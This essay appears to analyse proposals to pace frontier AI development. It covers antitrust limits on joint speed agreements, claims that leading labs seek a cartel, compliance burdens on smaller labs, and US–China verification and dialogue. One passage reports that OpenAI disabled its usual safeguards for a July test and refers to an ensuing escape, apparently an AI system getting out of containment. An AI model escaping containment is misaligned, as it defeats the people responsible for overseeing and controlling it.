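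The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a joint limit on AI progress as a restriction of output, and that a safety defense would then be unlikely to succeed. The firm cites the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. There, engineers had defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work, and the Court rejected the argument.

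Labs would face less antitrust risk if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own timetable. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partly protects joint research, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. However, this arrangement would not limit how fast labs develop AI, and a limit on speed is what could end a prisoner's dilemma.

Amodei asked for government mediation or an antitrust waiver so that competing labs could discuss joint limits, as Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. The next day, Altman wrote that labs didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work on safety, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The two positions are compatible. A lab can admit evaluators or postpone a training run by itself, but it needs legal protection to bargain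 with a rival over speed. Congress could also set the limit by law, which wouldn't require an agreement between labs.

The legal risk makes it harder to tell which game the labs are in. If they were in a coordination game but could not lawfully give one another the assurances they needed, they would keep racing just as they would in a prisoner's dilemma. A waiver would help distinguish the two cases. It could also help a real cartel, because companies that meet to discuss their research plans might learn enough to avoid competing on products and prices. Having government officials at the meetings would reduce that danger but might not remove it.

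### Who would profit from pacing

Critics suspect that the leaders want a cartel. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) points out that companies often welcome rules that suit them. A company that accepts a costly obligation gains an advantage if the government imposes the same obligation on its rivals. Anthropic wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier lab. The economist Bruce Yandle described coalitions of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which preachers want alcohol banned on moral grounds and smugglers support the ban because it is good for business. The article argues that in this case the same party has both motives.

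Such rules could be a heavy burden on small companies. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The same amount would be 20 percent of revenue for a developer earning $1 billion a year. A smaller lab would presumably need less evaluation, but some of the cost would be fixed. The article also raises concerns about open-source models, which compete with Anthropic's and whose developers may be less able to bear such burdens.

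Pacing could raise the leaders' profits even if it didn't affect newcomers. Each generation of models costs billions of dollars, and labs build it partly to avoid losing customers to one another. If they all agreed to wait, they could keep selling their current models and delay that expense, but customers would wait longer for better ones.

There are good replies to some of this. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) separates what Amodei promised from what he demanded. Letting in evaluators who may publish bad news is expensive and embarrassing for Anthropic, so it is a credible sign of concern, whereas limits on other labs burden it much less. In the second essay, Amodei also opposed a broad federal ban on state AI laws and said that complying with regulation should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking only protection would probably have wanted both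 the ban and the legal shield.

A limit that applied only to the most capable models would also let followers catch up, which a cartel would be unlikely to want. The critics' argument is therefore strongest against rules that cover followers too or that only large companies can afford to follow. Even if the leading labs would benefit from a rule, the danger it addresses may be real, just as the Baptists in Yandle's story may be right about alcohol.

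Higher profits under a common rule wouldn't prove that the labs were a cartel, because every lab in a prisoner's dilemma also gains when all of them slow down. A cartel gains at its customers' expense, while labs in a race can gain by avoiding a catastrophe that would also have hurt the public. A real rule could benefit the labs in both ways.

Il Foglio proposes stricter containment of tests, fast incident reporting and full liability for negligent releases instead of a limit on speed. OpenAI had deliberately disabled its usual safeguards for the July test, so better containment might well have prevented the escape. Liability would deter a lab less if the damage far exceeded what the lab could pay. Amodei and Mowshowitz want both liability and regulation.

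### The Chinese labs outside the agreement

Most proposals for pacing begin with American companies, so opponents object that Chinese labs would keep going and take the lead. Amodei largely accepts that premise. The second essay calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might reach powerful AI first. Amodei proposes slowing down while preserving the American lead through chip controls, better protection against theft and measures against distillation.

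Chinese models are about three to six months behind American ones, while Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. A unilateral American delay that long could use up the whole lead, unless chip controls widened it or Chinese labs, which learn partly from American models, also slowed down.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares the plan to the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a front-runner may pause while a laggard races. The column argues that in this model a laggard stops racing when it fears a catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply does not have this effect. It therefore criticises Amodei for writing three paragraphs about chips but only one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. Chip controls could still reduce risk in the model by making the careful country more likely to win, but they may also make China less willing to trust an American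 offer. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Verification would be harder between countries than between companies. According to the column, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from far away, but did not ban underground tests. The later SALT agreements, which Amodei offers as a model for a speed limit on self-improving AI, covered missiles that satellites could count. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering customers' questions, so a speed limit would probably require inspectors inside.

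After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In November, Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no agreement on this in the written statements.

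If the countries are in a coordination game, these contacts could help by showing each country that the other fears losing control. A shared channel for reporting incidents might also give a worried government evidence to persuade an unworried one. In a prisoner's dilemma, that reassurance would not be enough. The accounts of the November talks mention no limit on speed, and in the same month the United States tightened its controls on the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.
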